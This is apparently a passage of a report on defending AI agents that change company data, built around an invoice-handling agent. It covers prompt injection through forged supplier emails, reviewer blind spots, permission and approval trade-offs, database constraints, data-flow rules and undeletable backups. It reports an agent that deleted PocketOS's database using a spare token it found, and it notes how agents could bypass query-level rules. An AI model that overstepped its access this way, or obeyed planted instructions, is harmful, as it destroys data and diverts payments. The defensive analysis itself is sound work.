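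In failure B, the agent asks to mark invoice 5213 as paid. The user asked it to close invoices, and the call has the right form. The payment record names Marlow Print, but the invoice belongs to Marlow Paints. Both names are in tool results that auto mode hides from the reviewer, so the reviewer would have to approve the call without comparing them or block every correct update too.

Yang and colleagues measured a close equivalent in tasks where the agent cancels computing jobs by number. Even when the user's limits were stated, reviewers that saw no tool results missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% for reviewers that saw the results. But the accounts agent's tool results include emails from strangers, so a reviewer that can catch failure B is also exposed to the planted text that causes failure A.

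Claude Code offers a way around this. According to Anthropic's documentation, a company's own software can attach a note to a tool result, and the reviewer sees the note but not the rest of the result. After the agent looks up the invoice and the payment, the software could add the supplier number from each record. But software that has both numbers can compare them and block the update if they differ, without using a model.

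## Do these defences make agents useless or slow?

Critics of read-only access, permissions, sandboxes and human approval argue that a company can't get an agent that is both safe and useful by relying on them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restrictions strict enough to make an agent safe also remove actions that its work requires.
2. Review thorough enough to make an agent safe takes so long that the company loses the speed it wanted.
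3. Each of these defences works through restriction or review.
4. Therefore, a company that relies on them gets an agent that is unsafe, useless or slow.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that the company treats all of the agent's actions alike.

### Who makes the argument

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, by Summers and colleagues at Columbia, describes a tension between giving agents powerful tools and limiting them for safety. They don't think having a person verify every action can resolve it, because people tire of the requests and a company has a limited number of staff qualified to judge them. DAPLab adds that access controls can block sensitive data entirely but can't allow a useful calculation while forbidding a particular combination of records.

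DAPLab's *The Need for Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains why rare accidents matter so much. The savings from automation build up gradually, while a deleted database is a sudden loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A company may therefore refuse to give agents write access even if they nearly always behave well. DAPLab has a stake in this conclusion, since it is developing an alternative, data flow control, and looking for companies to deploy it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell agents, are among the companies that give the lab money or computing.

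A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues found no type of defence that combined strong protection with little effort from the user. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts, and they call sandboxes that block everything by default "safe but obstructive". They still consider people indispensable, because a model doesn't have the information a user left unsaid, so they want to improve approval rather than remove it.

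Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, studied 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Users of these products often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and a reviewing model they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no such permissions. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research.

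Companies with a commercial interest also make this argument. Anthropic promotes its automated reviewer as the way to avoid constant prompts. Tagliabue and Greco recommend the kind of branching data platform that their employer, Bauplan, sells. lakeFS's *Trust but Verify Agent Data Access* recommends that agents work on branches, with checks and a review before each merge, a workflow that lakeFS offers.

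### Tasks completed under restriction

Researchers can test whether a restriction makes an agent useless by counting how many tasks the agent completes with and without it. CaMeL and Progent are two well-known research defences to start with. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent calls any tools, so text planted in an email can't add steps to the program. Progent checks each tool call against rules on which tools the agent may use and what values it may pass to them.

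On an older benchmark, AgentDojo, some defences stopped nearly every attack with almost no loss of completed tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a harder test, with 60 open-ended tasks that take an average of 7.1 steps across about three applications. In every task, the agent has to adjust its plan midway and follow some genuine instructions from outside sources. Agents protected by CaMeL, or by two other defences that rely on an initial plan, completed far fewer tasks. Progent also did much worse as the number of tools grew, because it is hard to write accurate rules for many tools.

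*AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that when the AgentDyn researchers tested CaMeL, no attack succeeded with any model, but the agent also completed no tasks, even when nobody attacked it. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, so these results may partly reflect missing setup. A company that adopted CaMeL would have to do that setup itself.

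How much these defences hinder an agent also depends on its tasks. AutoDojo classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified. The other 42 leave open either a detail or the action itself. Closing invoices whose payments have cleared is closer to a fully specified task. Restrictions have hindered agents little on more predictable work. For example, Claude Code completed about as many routine file tasks with Zhong and colleagues' staged file system as without it.

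The results of a September comparison by Summers and colleagues fit the pattern the critics describe. They tested nine existing defences on AgentDyn, using one open-weight model, Qwen3 235B. Six, including CaMeL and Progent, stopped most attacks, but the agent completed few tasks. With the other three, the agent completed many tasks, but attacks succeeded nearly as often as with no defence.

The researchers also tested their own method, *Environment Steering*, which checks where the values in each tool call came from. With it, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. They then kept the rules the same and changed only what happened when the agent broke one.

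| When the agent breaks a rule | Change in tasks completed | Approximate share completed |
|---|---|---|
| There are no rules | – | 55% |
| The software ends the task | −36.2 points | 18% |
| The software refuses the call with a general warning | −10.5 points | 44% |
| The software refuses the call, explains the rule and lists the permitted sources | +6.5 points | 61% |

All three versions with rules cut successful attacks to about zero. The same rules removed most of the agent's usefulness or none of it, depending on how the software refused a call. When the software explained its refusals, the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection, probably because attackers no longer diverted it.

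These results come from the group that invented the method, and they cover one kind of attack. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the rules for each task after the researchers had corrected a few examples by hand. In a separate test on AgentDojo, a model that was already nearly perfect completed fewer tasks with such rules because they were too strict. A company would have to write or generate its own rules, and some would be wrong.

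The finding about refusals is useful even without the rest of the method. If the accounts agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, the connector could return a message saying that clerks handle such changes and where to file a request. With only a bare permission error, the agent has to guess what to do next. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so after guessing wrongly how to handle a credential error.

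### Rules, approval and automated review compared

In August 2026, Yan compared restriction and review in the experiment where people supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The user's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach. One group approved every action, another answered only prompts from an automated reviewer, and a third wrote four standing rules before the day began.

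| Average result | Approval of every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Users' own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | Also high |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

None of the three arrangements made the assistant useless, since nearly all the required work got done. But approval of every action was the slowest and still let through about two in five overreaching actions. The group that wrote rules blocked the least. After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between that group and approval of every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between it and automated review did not.

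For automated review, a model sorted the 18 actions before the experiment and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. Users then approved 46% of those seven, which shows that a good warning can fail when the person who receives it is inclined to say yes. If the model had blocked the ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. The model judged each action only once, so these figures are weak evidence of its reliability.

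Rules that settled a question in advance worked better, but the "never" rules blocked 11 required actions as well as 31 overreaching ones. A "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any required actions, because the task didn't require private data, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. They wrote their rules without knowing what the day would involve, as administrators do when they set permissions.

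People in the rules group saved an average of 13 seconds over approving every action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and about 31 seconds writing the rules. If they reused the rules on a similar second day, they would save about 44 of the 142 seconds that approving every action takes. Yan expects such savings to build up, but the weaker protection would also continue.

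The setting was artificial, with a scripted day and no real money or data at risk. The later additions to the rules group don't explain its weaker protection, because the gap was similar among the participants Yan assigned at random. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so a company can't rely on users' impressions to tell which arrangement protects it best.

### Four hundred decisions a day

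Part of the delay from human approval can be calculated. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16.3 and 38.6 seconds, depending on what the screen showed. If an agent sent 100 requests a day and each decision took that long, the approver would spend about 27 to 64 minutes a day on that agent.

| What the approver sees | One agent, 100 requests | Four agents, 400 requests | Ten agents, 1,000 requests |
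|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 27 minutes | 1.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details of the call | 39 minutes | 2.6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Facts arranged around the consequence | 55 minutes | 3.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Full log in time order | 64 minutes | 4.3 hours | 10.7 hours |

These totals are calculated from a median, so a few requests that need investigation would raise them. But Yan's participants took only about eight seconds for each everyday action, and at that speed 400 decisions would take about 53 minutes.

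The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of agents, but an approver's time is limited. A person who works eight hours without a break and takes 33.2 seconds per request can clear about 870 requests, which is what eight or nine agents generate. Adding another agent would not increase the amount of finished work. All the agents would wait longer for answers, because each one pauses until its own request is reviewed.

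Whether four hours is too long depends on how much manual work the approvals replace. If a clerk needs two minutes to close an invoice by hand, 400 closures take more than 13 hours, and approving them from a full log takes less than a third of that. But if the agent sends four requests for each closure, 400 approvals cover only 100 invoices. The clerk could close those by hand in 3.3 hours, which is less time than the approvals take.

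People may remove a defence they find too slow. Some of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage had approved everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, so human approval no longer protected them.

### What Anthropic's productivity figures show

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If every action had needed approval, the agent would have stopped at its first request and waited for Zhou to return.

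The ninefold figure measures how long agents run without interruption, not how much work they finish. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it doesn't describe a study design that could show auto mode caused the increase. The developers who switched may already have been the most productive, or may have had more of the routine work that suits an unattended agent. Their companies may also have bought other tools or set up automated tests at the same time. To isolate the effect of auto mode, Anthropic would have to assign developers to the two modes at random and compare their output.

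A pull request is also a weak measure of value, since an agent can split one change into three or submit changes that reviewers reject. Even if both figures are taken at face value, uninterrupted work rose ninefold while output rose only 25%, which suggests that permission prompts weren't the main limit on output. People still have to decide what to build and review the results, and those jobs take as long as before.

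### Where restriction and delay cost little

Much of the work companies give agents doesn't change any records. Ang and colleagues describe today's data agents as largely read-only, which limits the harm they can do. An agent that estimates last quarter's revenue works just as well with a read-only database role, so the claim that these defences make agents useless doesn't apply to it. The Columbia researchers would answer that companies gain more from agents that file the taxes than from agents that report on them. That is probably right, but it limits their argument to work that has to change data.

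Delay can also be the purpose of a defence. A company may wait for a phone call before it changes a supplier's bank details because it can't count on getting the money back once the payment has gone. The wait often does no harm. If the next payment run is on Friday, a change that a clerk confirms on Thursday takes effect as soon as one that an agent makes on Monday. A 48-hour delay on deleting PocketOS's storage would also have done no harm, since the company didn't want the storage deleted.

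Companies can also set gates according to how easily they can reverse an action and how much damage it could do. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale like this, with 0 for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 for damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that spots compromised business accounts. It makes routine decisions automatically and keeps a human reviewer only for a subset of accounts where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business.

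Developers who like auto mode set similar limits on it. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each tool call when a session touches production infrastructure. Zhou does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and an engineering manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Vorwerck's interviews come from Anthropic's marketing, so they don't show how common these habits are, but the speakers had no obvious reason to invent limits on a product they were praising.

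Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a tool in which a small model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to a person. If a company could safely do this with 400 daily requests, an approver would have 40 left to review. At the measured speeds, those would take 11 to 26 minutes, so the approver would have time to spend several minutes on each one that looked odd.

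### Tiers for the accounts agent

For the accounts agent, the company could sort actions like this:

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Likely harm from one mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice or draft a reply | There is nothing to reverse | A wrong answer that a clerk relies on | None before it runs |
| Mark an invoice paid | Yes, but a supplier may already have missed a payment | One late or duplicate payment | Automatic check against the payment, with mismatches sent to a clerk |
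| Send a standard notice to the address on file | No, but the company can send a correction | A confused supplier | A 30-minute wait during which a clerk can cancel it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | A payment lost to fraud | A clerk phones the supplier and enters the change |
| Delete invoices or change permissions | Perhaps, from a backup | Loss of the accounts | The agent has no permission |

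The waiting period for notices resembles Yan's suggestion for reversible actions: a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, with a chance to undo it afterwards. A company can extend this to standard notices, because a mistake in one does little harm. It shouldn't do so for bank transfers, because a transfer would go ahead unreviewed if the clerk were away from the desk.

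Suppose the 400 daily requests consist of 290 lookups and drafts, 80 invoice closures, 29 notices and one change of bank details. The phone call about the bank details takes ten minutes. If four closures fail the automatic check and each takes two minutes to sort out, that adds eight minutes, and skimming the notices might add five more. The clerk then spends about 23 minutes a day on the agent, compared with 1.8 to 4.3 hours for approving everything. The mix of requests is invented, but the clerk would still save time if it changed a lot, because most of the requests don't need a person.

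The company still has to put each action in the right tier. Yan had a model sort tools by consequence from their names and descriptions, then used the labels to simulate a rule against one category of action. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A company with a dozen narrow tools can sort them by hand, but a shell or a tool that runs any SQL doesn't fit in one tier because it can perform actions from all of them.

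Some actions also seem to belong in one tier but actually belong in another, as the PocketOS deletion did. The software that chooses the tier therefore has to check the action's target with the hosting service or database, as a good approval prompt would.

One wrongly closed invoice is easy to fix, but 80 could leave dozens of suppliers unpaid before anyone notices, so the company should cap how many the agent can close in a day. A cap won't catch the sequences that Hossain and colleagues studied, where each step looks harmless but together they send out data that the user wanted to keep internal. To guard against these, the company can let the agent send only standard notices, with fields that the software fills in from the supplier's own record.

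### How much of the argument survives

The claim that these defences make agents slow is well supported when a person must approve every action. The hours of review grow with every agent a company adds, and Yan's participants still let through about 40% of the overreach after checking each action. DAPLab's *Trustworthy, Safe, Efficient and Reliable Agents* asserts that human oversight "breaks under scale", and the growing hours support that for this kind of oversight. They are not a reason to drop human approval for a handful of bank changes a week.

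The claim that these defences make agents useless has weaker support. Defences that fix a plan in advance did badly on open-ended tasks, but researchers built those benchmarks to be difficult, and Summers and colleagues' own experiment shows that agents can complete tasks under strict rules. The critics have a stronger case with coding agents, whose work changes so often that a fixed set of permissions will usually be too tight or too loose.

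Sorting actions into tiers still leaves one group that neither permissions nor human approval handles well. The accounts agent closes invoices too often for a clerk to check each one carefully, and its permissions allow wrong closures as well as correct ones. This tier therefore depends entirely on the automatic check of every closure against the payment, which the agent must not be able to skip.

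## Rules and recovery inside the data system

An agent can't skip a check that the database runs on every change. Critics of the usual defences therefore want companies to write rules about which changes are allowed and have the data system enforce them, whatever the agent intends. No set of rules covers everything, so the company also needs a copy of its data that the agent can't reach.

### Constraints and row caps

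Databases have long enforced simple rules of this kind through constraints, which are conditions on a table. The database returns an error for any write that would break one. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* describes several types that would suit the accounts database.

| Constraint | Rule for invoices | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Not-null | Every invoice has an amount | An invoice with the amount left out |
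| Check | The amount is above zero | A negative amount |
| Unique | A supplier can't use an invoice number twice | A second copy of an invoice, which the company might pay again |
| Foreign key | The supplier number exists in the suppliers table | An invoice for a supplier that the agent made up |

A check constraint accepts a missing value, so the amount column also needs a not-null constraint. A foreign key also determines what happens when someone deletes a supplier that still has invoices. By default, the database refuses the deletion. If a developer has chosen the CASCADE option, the database deletes the invoices too, so one wrong call can remove far more data.

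None of these constraints stops failure B, because a Marlow Paints invoice marked as paid is a valid row. The mistake shows only when someone compares the invoice with the payments table, and a PostgreSQL check constraint can't reliably check data outside the new row. A developer can write a trigger, a procedure that the database runs at each write, to look up the payment. But the trigger checks the payment only at that moment, so it wouldn't detect a later reversal by the bank.

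Oracle added assertions, which are rules that span several tables, in release 23.26.1 of its database. One of Oracle's examples requires every quiz answer to arrive while the question is open. The accounts company could assert that every paid invoice has a cleared payment to the same supplier for the same amount. The database would reject failure B, and it would also reject a payment reversal unless someone reopened the invoice too. According to Oracle's *Database Architecture*, assertions handle simultaneous changes by default, while triggers that involve several tables need complex code.

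A row cap limits how many rows one statement may change. It guards against a missing condition, which could make an agent close every invoice instead of one. Liquibase, a tool for managing database changes, can flag UPDATE statements that would affect more than 50 rows. PostgREST, a program that gives web applications access to PostgreSQL, has a similar cap, described in its *Prefer Header* documentation. With the cap set to ten, a request to delete 14 rows fails. Because the caller sets this cap, it can catch a careful agent's mistake but doesn't protect against a hijacked agent. PostgREST also ignores the cap under its default settings.

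The company could instead put the cap in a trigger, where the agent can't change it. But a cap on the number of rows each statement can change doesn't check whether the changes are correct. It would miss Failure B, which changes only one row, and an agent that wrongly closes 80 invoices one at a time.

### The tax agent's rules

Summers and colleagues at Columbia proposed data flow control, which adds conditions on where a value came from. Their main example is a tax agent that copies card receipts into a table of expenses and estimates what share of each purchase was for business.

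DAPLab points out that blocking access to the meal receipts would stop the agent from doing its job, because it has to read every receipt. A check constraint on the expenses table wouldn't work either, because only the receipts table records which purchases were meals.

A data flow rule has four main parts:

- SOURCE names the table that the data comes from.
- SINK names the table that the query writes to.
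- CONSTRAINT gives a condition on the new row and the source rows behind it.
- ON FAIL specifies what happens if the condition is false.

The 50% limit on meals becomes this rule:

```
SOURCE Receipts
SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.category <> 'Meal' OR Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose the agent tries to deduct a steak dinner in full. The rule applies because the query reads from Receipts and writes to Expenses. The receipt's category is "Meal" and the business share is 100%, so neither half of the condition is true. REMOVE drops that row and saves the others, and the agent gets a warning.

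Another rule requires every expense to derive from a real receipt:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts
SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Expenses.id = Receipts.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

If the agent invents the purchase of a Porsche, the new row in Expenses doesn't come from a receipt, so KILL cancels the whole query and returns an error. REQUIRED makes the rule reject any write to Expenses that doesn't take its data from Receipts, even if the agent has typed in values identical to those on a real receipt.

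Without the receipt rule, the agent could get around the meal rule by typing in the steak dinner as a new expense. The meal rule wouldn't apply because the query never read a receipt. The receipt rule compares only identifiers, so an expense with a real receipt's identifier and an inflated cost would still pass both rules unless the company also required the costs to match.

Rules can also restrict what a query returns. To protect privacy, the tax service could require every published figure to combine receipts from at least two users. The system would then count the users behind each row of the result and drop any row with only one. Ordinary constraints can't do this because they apply only to stored data.

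Oracle now has assertions, and one could stop the agent's illegal meal deduction by comparing the expense and receipt tables, because each expense carries its receipt's identifier. DAPLab's claim that existing mechanisms can't stop the deduction is therefore too strong. Data flow control has a clearer advantage for query results and for saved rows that don't identify their source.

### How the check runs inside the query

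In database research, a result's provenance is the record of which source rows produced it. A system could enforce data flow rules by recording every query's provenance and checking it afterwards, but the record can be far larger than the result. For example, a query that adds up a million receipts returns one number, but its provenance lists every receipt. According to Summers and Wu, recording provenance can make a query take anywhere from 20% longer to 10,000 times as long.

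Their system, Passant, avoids this by rewriting the agent's query so that it computes only what the rule needs. For the meal rule, the rewritten query would look roughly like this:

```sql
INSERT INTO Expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT *, predict_biz_use(item) AS biz_use
      FROM Receipts) AS r
WHERE category <> 'Meal' OR biz_use <= 0.5;
```

The agent wrote everything except the last line and the inner query that supplies the category to that line. The database runs it all as one query and keeps no other record of where each row came from. Under the privacy rule, a query that totals costs by department would also count the users in each department, drop departments with only one user, and then discard the count.

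A rule must also give the same answer however the database carries out the query. Suppose a row *t* matches two receipts, *s1* and *s2*. The database can match *t* with each receipt and then add up the results, which gives *t × s1 + t × s2*. It can also add up the receipts first, which gives *t × (s1 + s2)*. Both produce the same total, but a rule that counted the terms would find four in one formula and three in the other. Summers and Wu therefore define rules on the expanded form, which is the same either way.

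The overhead tests used the TPC-H database benchmark. The test rule never removed any rows, so the database couldn't save time by discarding data early.

| Method, tested on DuckDB | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| Passant's rewriting | Less than 10% on every query except one |
| Recording provenance through a rewritten query | 2,000% to 75,000% on the worst queries |
| Recording provenance inside the database engine | 300% to 700% on the worst queries |

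Averaged over the benchmark, Passant added almost no time on any of the five engines tested (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server). In DAPLab's example, a query that took 100 milliseconds takes 100.11 milliseconds with the rule. The exception was a query that only checks whether a matching row exists, because a database can normally stop at the first match, but the rewritten query has to find them all.

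The inventors ran these tests themselves, mostly on a laptop and with one simple rule at a time. The benchmark consists of large analytical queries, where a small extra check adds little to the running time, whereas an accounts agent mostly sends short updates. In a separate test of 1,000 such updates, 30% of them forbidden, Passant made no mistakes, but its overhead was more noticeable because each update did little work. GPT-5.2 also judged every update correctly but took about a hundred times as long.

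### A rule for the accounts agent

The accounts company could write a similar rule that allows a payment status to change only if the change derives from a matching bank record. This version assumes that the payments table comes from the bank and that its payee column holds a supplier number:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED payments AS p
SINK invoices AS i
CONSTRAINT i.status = 'paid'
  AND p.payee = i.supplier_id
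  AND p.amount = i.amount
  AND p.cleared_on IS NOT NULL
ON FAIL KILL
```

The agent's update now has to draw on the payment that justifies it:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid'
FROM payments
WHERE invoices.id = 5213 AND payments.id = 882;
```

In failure B, payment 882 went to Marlow Print, but invoice 5213 belongs to Marlow Paints.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Close invoice 5213 without using a payment | Error, because the change has no source |
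| Close invoice 5213 using payment 882 | Error, because the supplier numbers differ |
| Close Marlow Print's invoice using payment 882 | Saved |

The rule stops failure B because it takes the supplier number from the bank record. An Oracle assertion or a carefully written trigger would stop it too, and a company that already uses either may not need a new system for this one check.

The rule would need more work before real use. If Marlow Print has two open invoices for the same amount, one payment could close both. A table that links each payment to one invoice, with a unique constraint on the payment number, would prevent this. Clerks also need an exception so that they can correct an invoice without a payment. The notation allows exceptions because a rule can look up who is running the query.

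The rule does not prevent failure A, which changes the suppliers table. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that a new bank account must come from a confirmed change. A clerk would phone the supplier and then record the confirmation in a separate table that the agent has no permission to write to. The forged email creates no confirmation, so the database would refuse the new account number.

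Accepting the email as the source would be a mistake, because the forged email contains the attacker's account number and the change would satisfy the rule. When a value has to come from text that outsiders can write, Summers and colleagues also have a model check whether someone planted it through prompt injection. This check might catch an instruction aimed at the agent, but it is less likely to catch a plain forged notice, which contains no such instruction.

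### What the rules miss

Someone has to foresee each kind of harmful change and describe it correctly. An example in Summers and Wu's paper shows how easily this goes wrong. Because receipt categories can be messy, a version of the meal rule uses a model to check whether each receipt is for a meal. As printed, the rule allows a full deduction for receipts the model identifies as meals, so it would let the steak dinner through and remove a laptop used entirely for work.

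Models can help write rules but need close guidance. Summers and colleagues tell the model not to limit searches to the exact words of the user's request, because an agent may need to try many searches. They also forbid rules on an email's "cc" field, because such a rule doesn't compile and blocks every email. With thousands of rules, an administrator would have to work out how each new rule affects the others, which the Columbia group lists as an unsolved problem.

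A rule that checks a change against a source record will accept the change even if the record is false. If the bank feed contains an error, or someone enters a payment that never happened, the invoice closes because the record matches. Likewise, the tax agent could expense the Porsche if it could first add a false receipt. A company should therefore not let the agent write to any table that the rules use as a source.

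Passant rewrites queries before they reach the database, so it works with different engines. But an agent that found another way into the database, as the PocketOS agent found a spare token, could bypass Passant's rules. Built-in constraints and triggers are harder to bypass this way because they apply to every ordinary connection.

The system is also limited to queries where adding source data can't remove a result. It doesn't handle a query for invoices with no matching payment, because a new payment takes an invoice off the list.

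Passant also checks one query at a time. If the tax agent copies receipts into a working table and later creates expenses from that table, Passant loses the link to the original receipts. The group's newer version checks individual tool calls but does not yet support rules that cover several steps. Once an agent has read a payment record and typed its details into another program, the database can't trace those details back to the record.

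Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to track data across an agent's steps by labelling each item with how far the agent can trust it and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. Everything the accounts agent produced after reading an outside email could therefore count as untrusted. If the company barred untrusted data from changing invoices, the agent might be unable to finish its work.

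### Two permitted totals that reveal a secret

Checking each query separately can also miss a leak. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that requests a department's total travel expenses, then the same total without one employee. If all 12 people claimed $18,400 and the total without that employee is $17,150, subtraction shows that the employee claimed $1,250.

Each total combines many people's expenses, so both satisfy the privacy rule. To catch the leak, the system would have to check the two queries together. It would also have to track the totals outside the database, because the agent can do the subtraction in a Python program or report both numbers. An older research system, DataLawyer, supports rules that refer to other queries, but according to Summers and Wu it more than doubles the time every query takes.

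### Backups that the agent can't delete

Recovery can repair damage that no one anticipated when writing the rules, if a good copy of the data survives. At PocketOS, the backups visible to the company disappeared along with the database.

NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is about attackers who destroy backups before demanding a ransom. Several of its measures would also protect against an agent with an administrator's credentials:

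- The backup service refuses to change or delete a backup until the end of a period that the company set in advance.
- It refuses destructive requests from every customer account, including accounts that programs use. The company must authorise any exception through a separate channel.
- A deleted backup disappears from view but remains recoverable for a time, in storage that customer accounts can't alter.
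- The service delays a deletion and alerts the company.

The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. Otherwise, a program that rapidly backs up damaged data could replace the last good copy. Companies need to protect the keys to encrypted backups, because deleting a key makes the backup useless. They also need to test regularly that they can restore from their backups.

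Snowflake sells backups that nobody, including the account's administrator, can alter or delete, according to the company's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026). These backups would survive even if an agent had every permission on the original tables. The same protection could make it hard for a company to erase personal data before the retention period ends, so the company should choose that period carefully.

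Abdelwahab explains that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as storage. According to an automated reply in the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway emails administrators a link to cancel the deletion, which works for 48 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so at a company that closed for the weekend, the link would have expired before anyone returned.

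Point-in-time restore is useful when an agent has damaged records but the database still works. The database system keeps a full backup and a log of every later change. If an agent deletes invoices at 2.03 p.m., an administrator can load the backup and replay the log up to 2.02 p.m. Restoring the whole production database would also undo every correct change made since then, so it is usually better to restore to a separate database and copy back only the missing invoices.

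This requires someone to notice the damage and know which rows it affected. A deleted table is obvious within minutes, but failure B may go unnoticed until Marlow Paints complains weeks later. By then the log may no longer go back far enough. Even if it does, correcting one invoice by hand is easier than restoring a database.

### What a restore can't undo

| What happened | What the company can restore | What remains |
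|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted invoices | The invoices, up to the last saved change | Work done since then and the cost of the interruption |
| The agent emailed out bank details | Nothing, because the company still has its own copy | The recipient has the details |
| The agent changed a supplier's bank account (failure A) | The correct account number | The money has gone to the attacker |
| The agent closed the wrong invoice (failure B) | The correct status | Marlow Paints has gone unpaid, and the company may have paid Marlow Print twice |

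Some kinds of damage are easier to repair than others. The company can replace a stolen access key so that the old one stops working, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but only before the attacker moves the money.

People and other systems may also have acted on the wrong record before anyone corrected it. Marlow Paints may have stopped deliveries, and an accountant may have used the ledger to file a tax return. Correcting the invoice won't restart the deliveries or amend the return. With a log of which reports and systems used the record, the company would at least know whom to contact.
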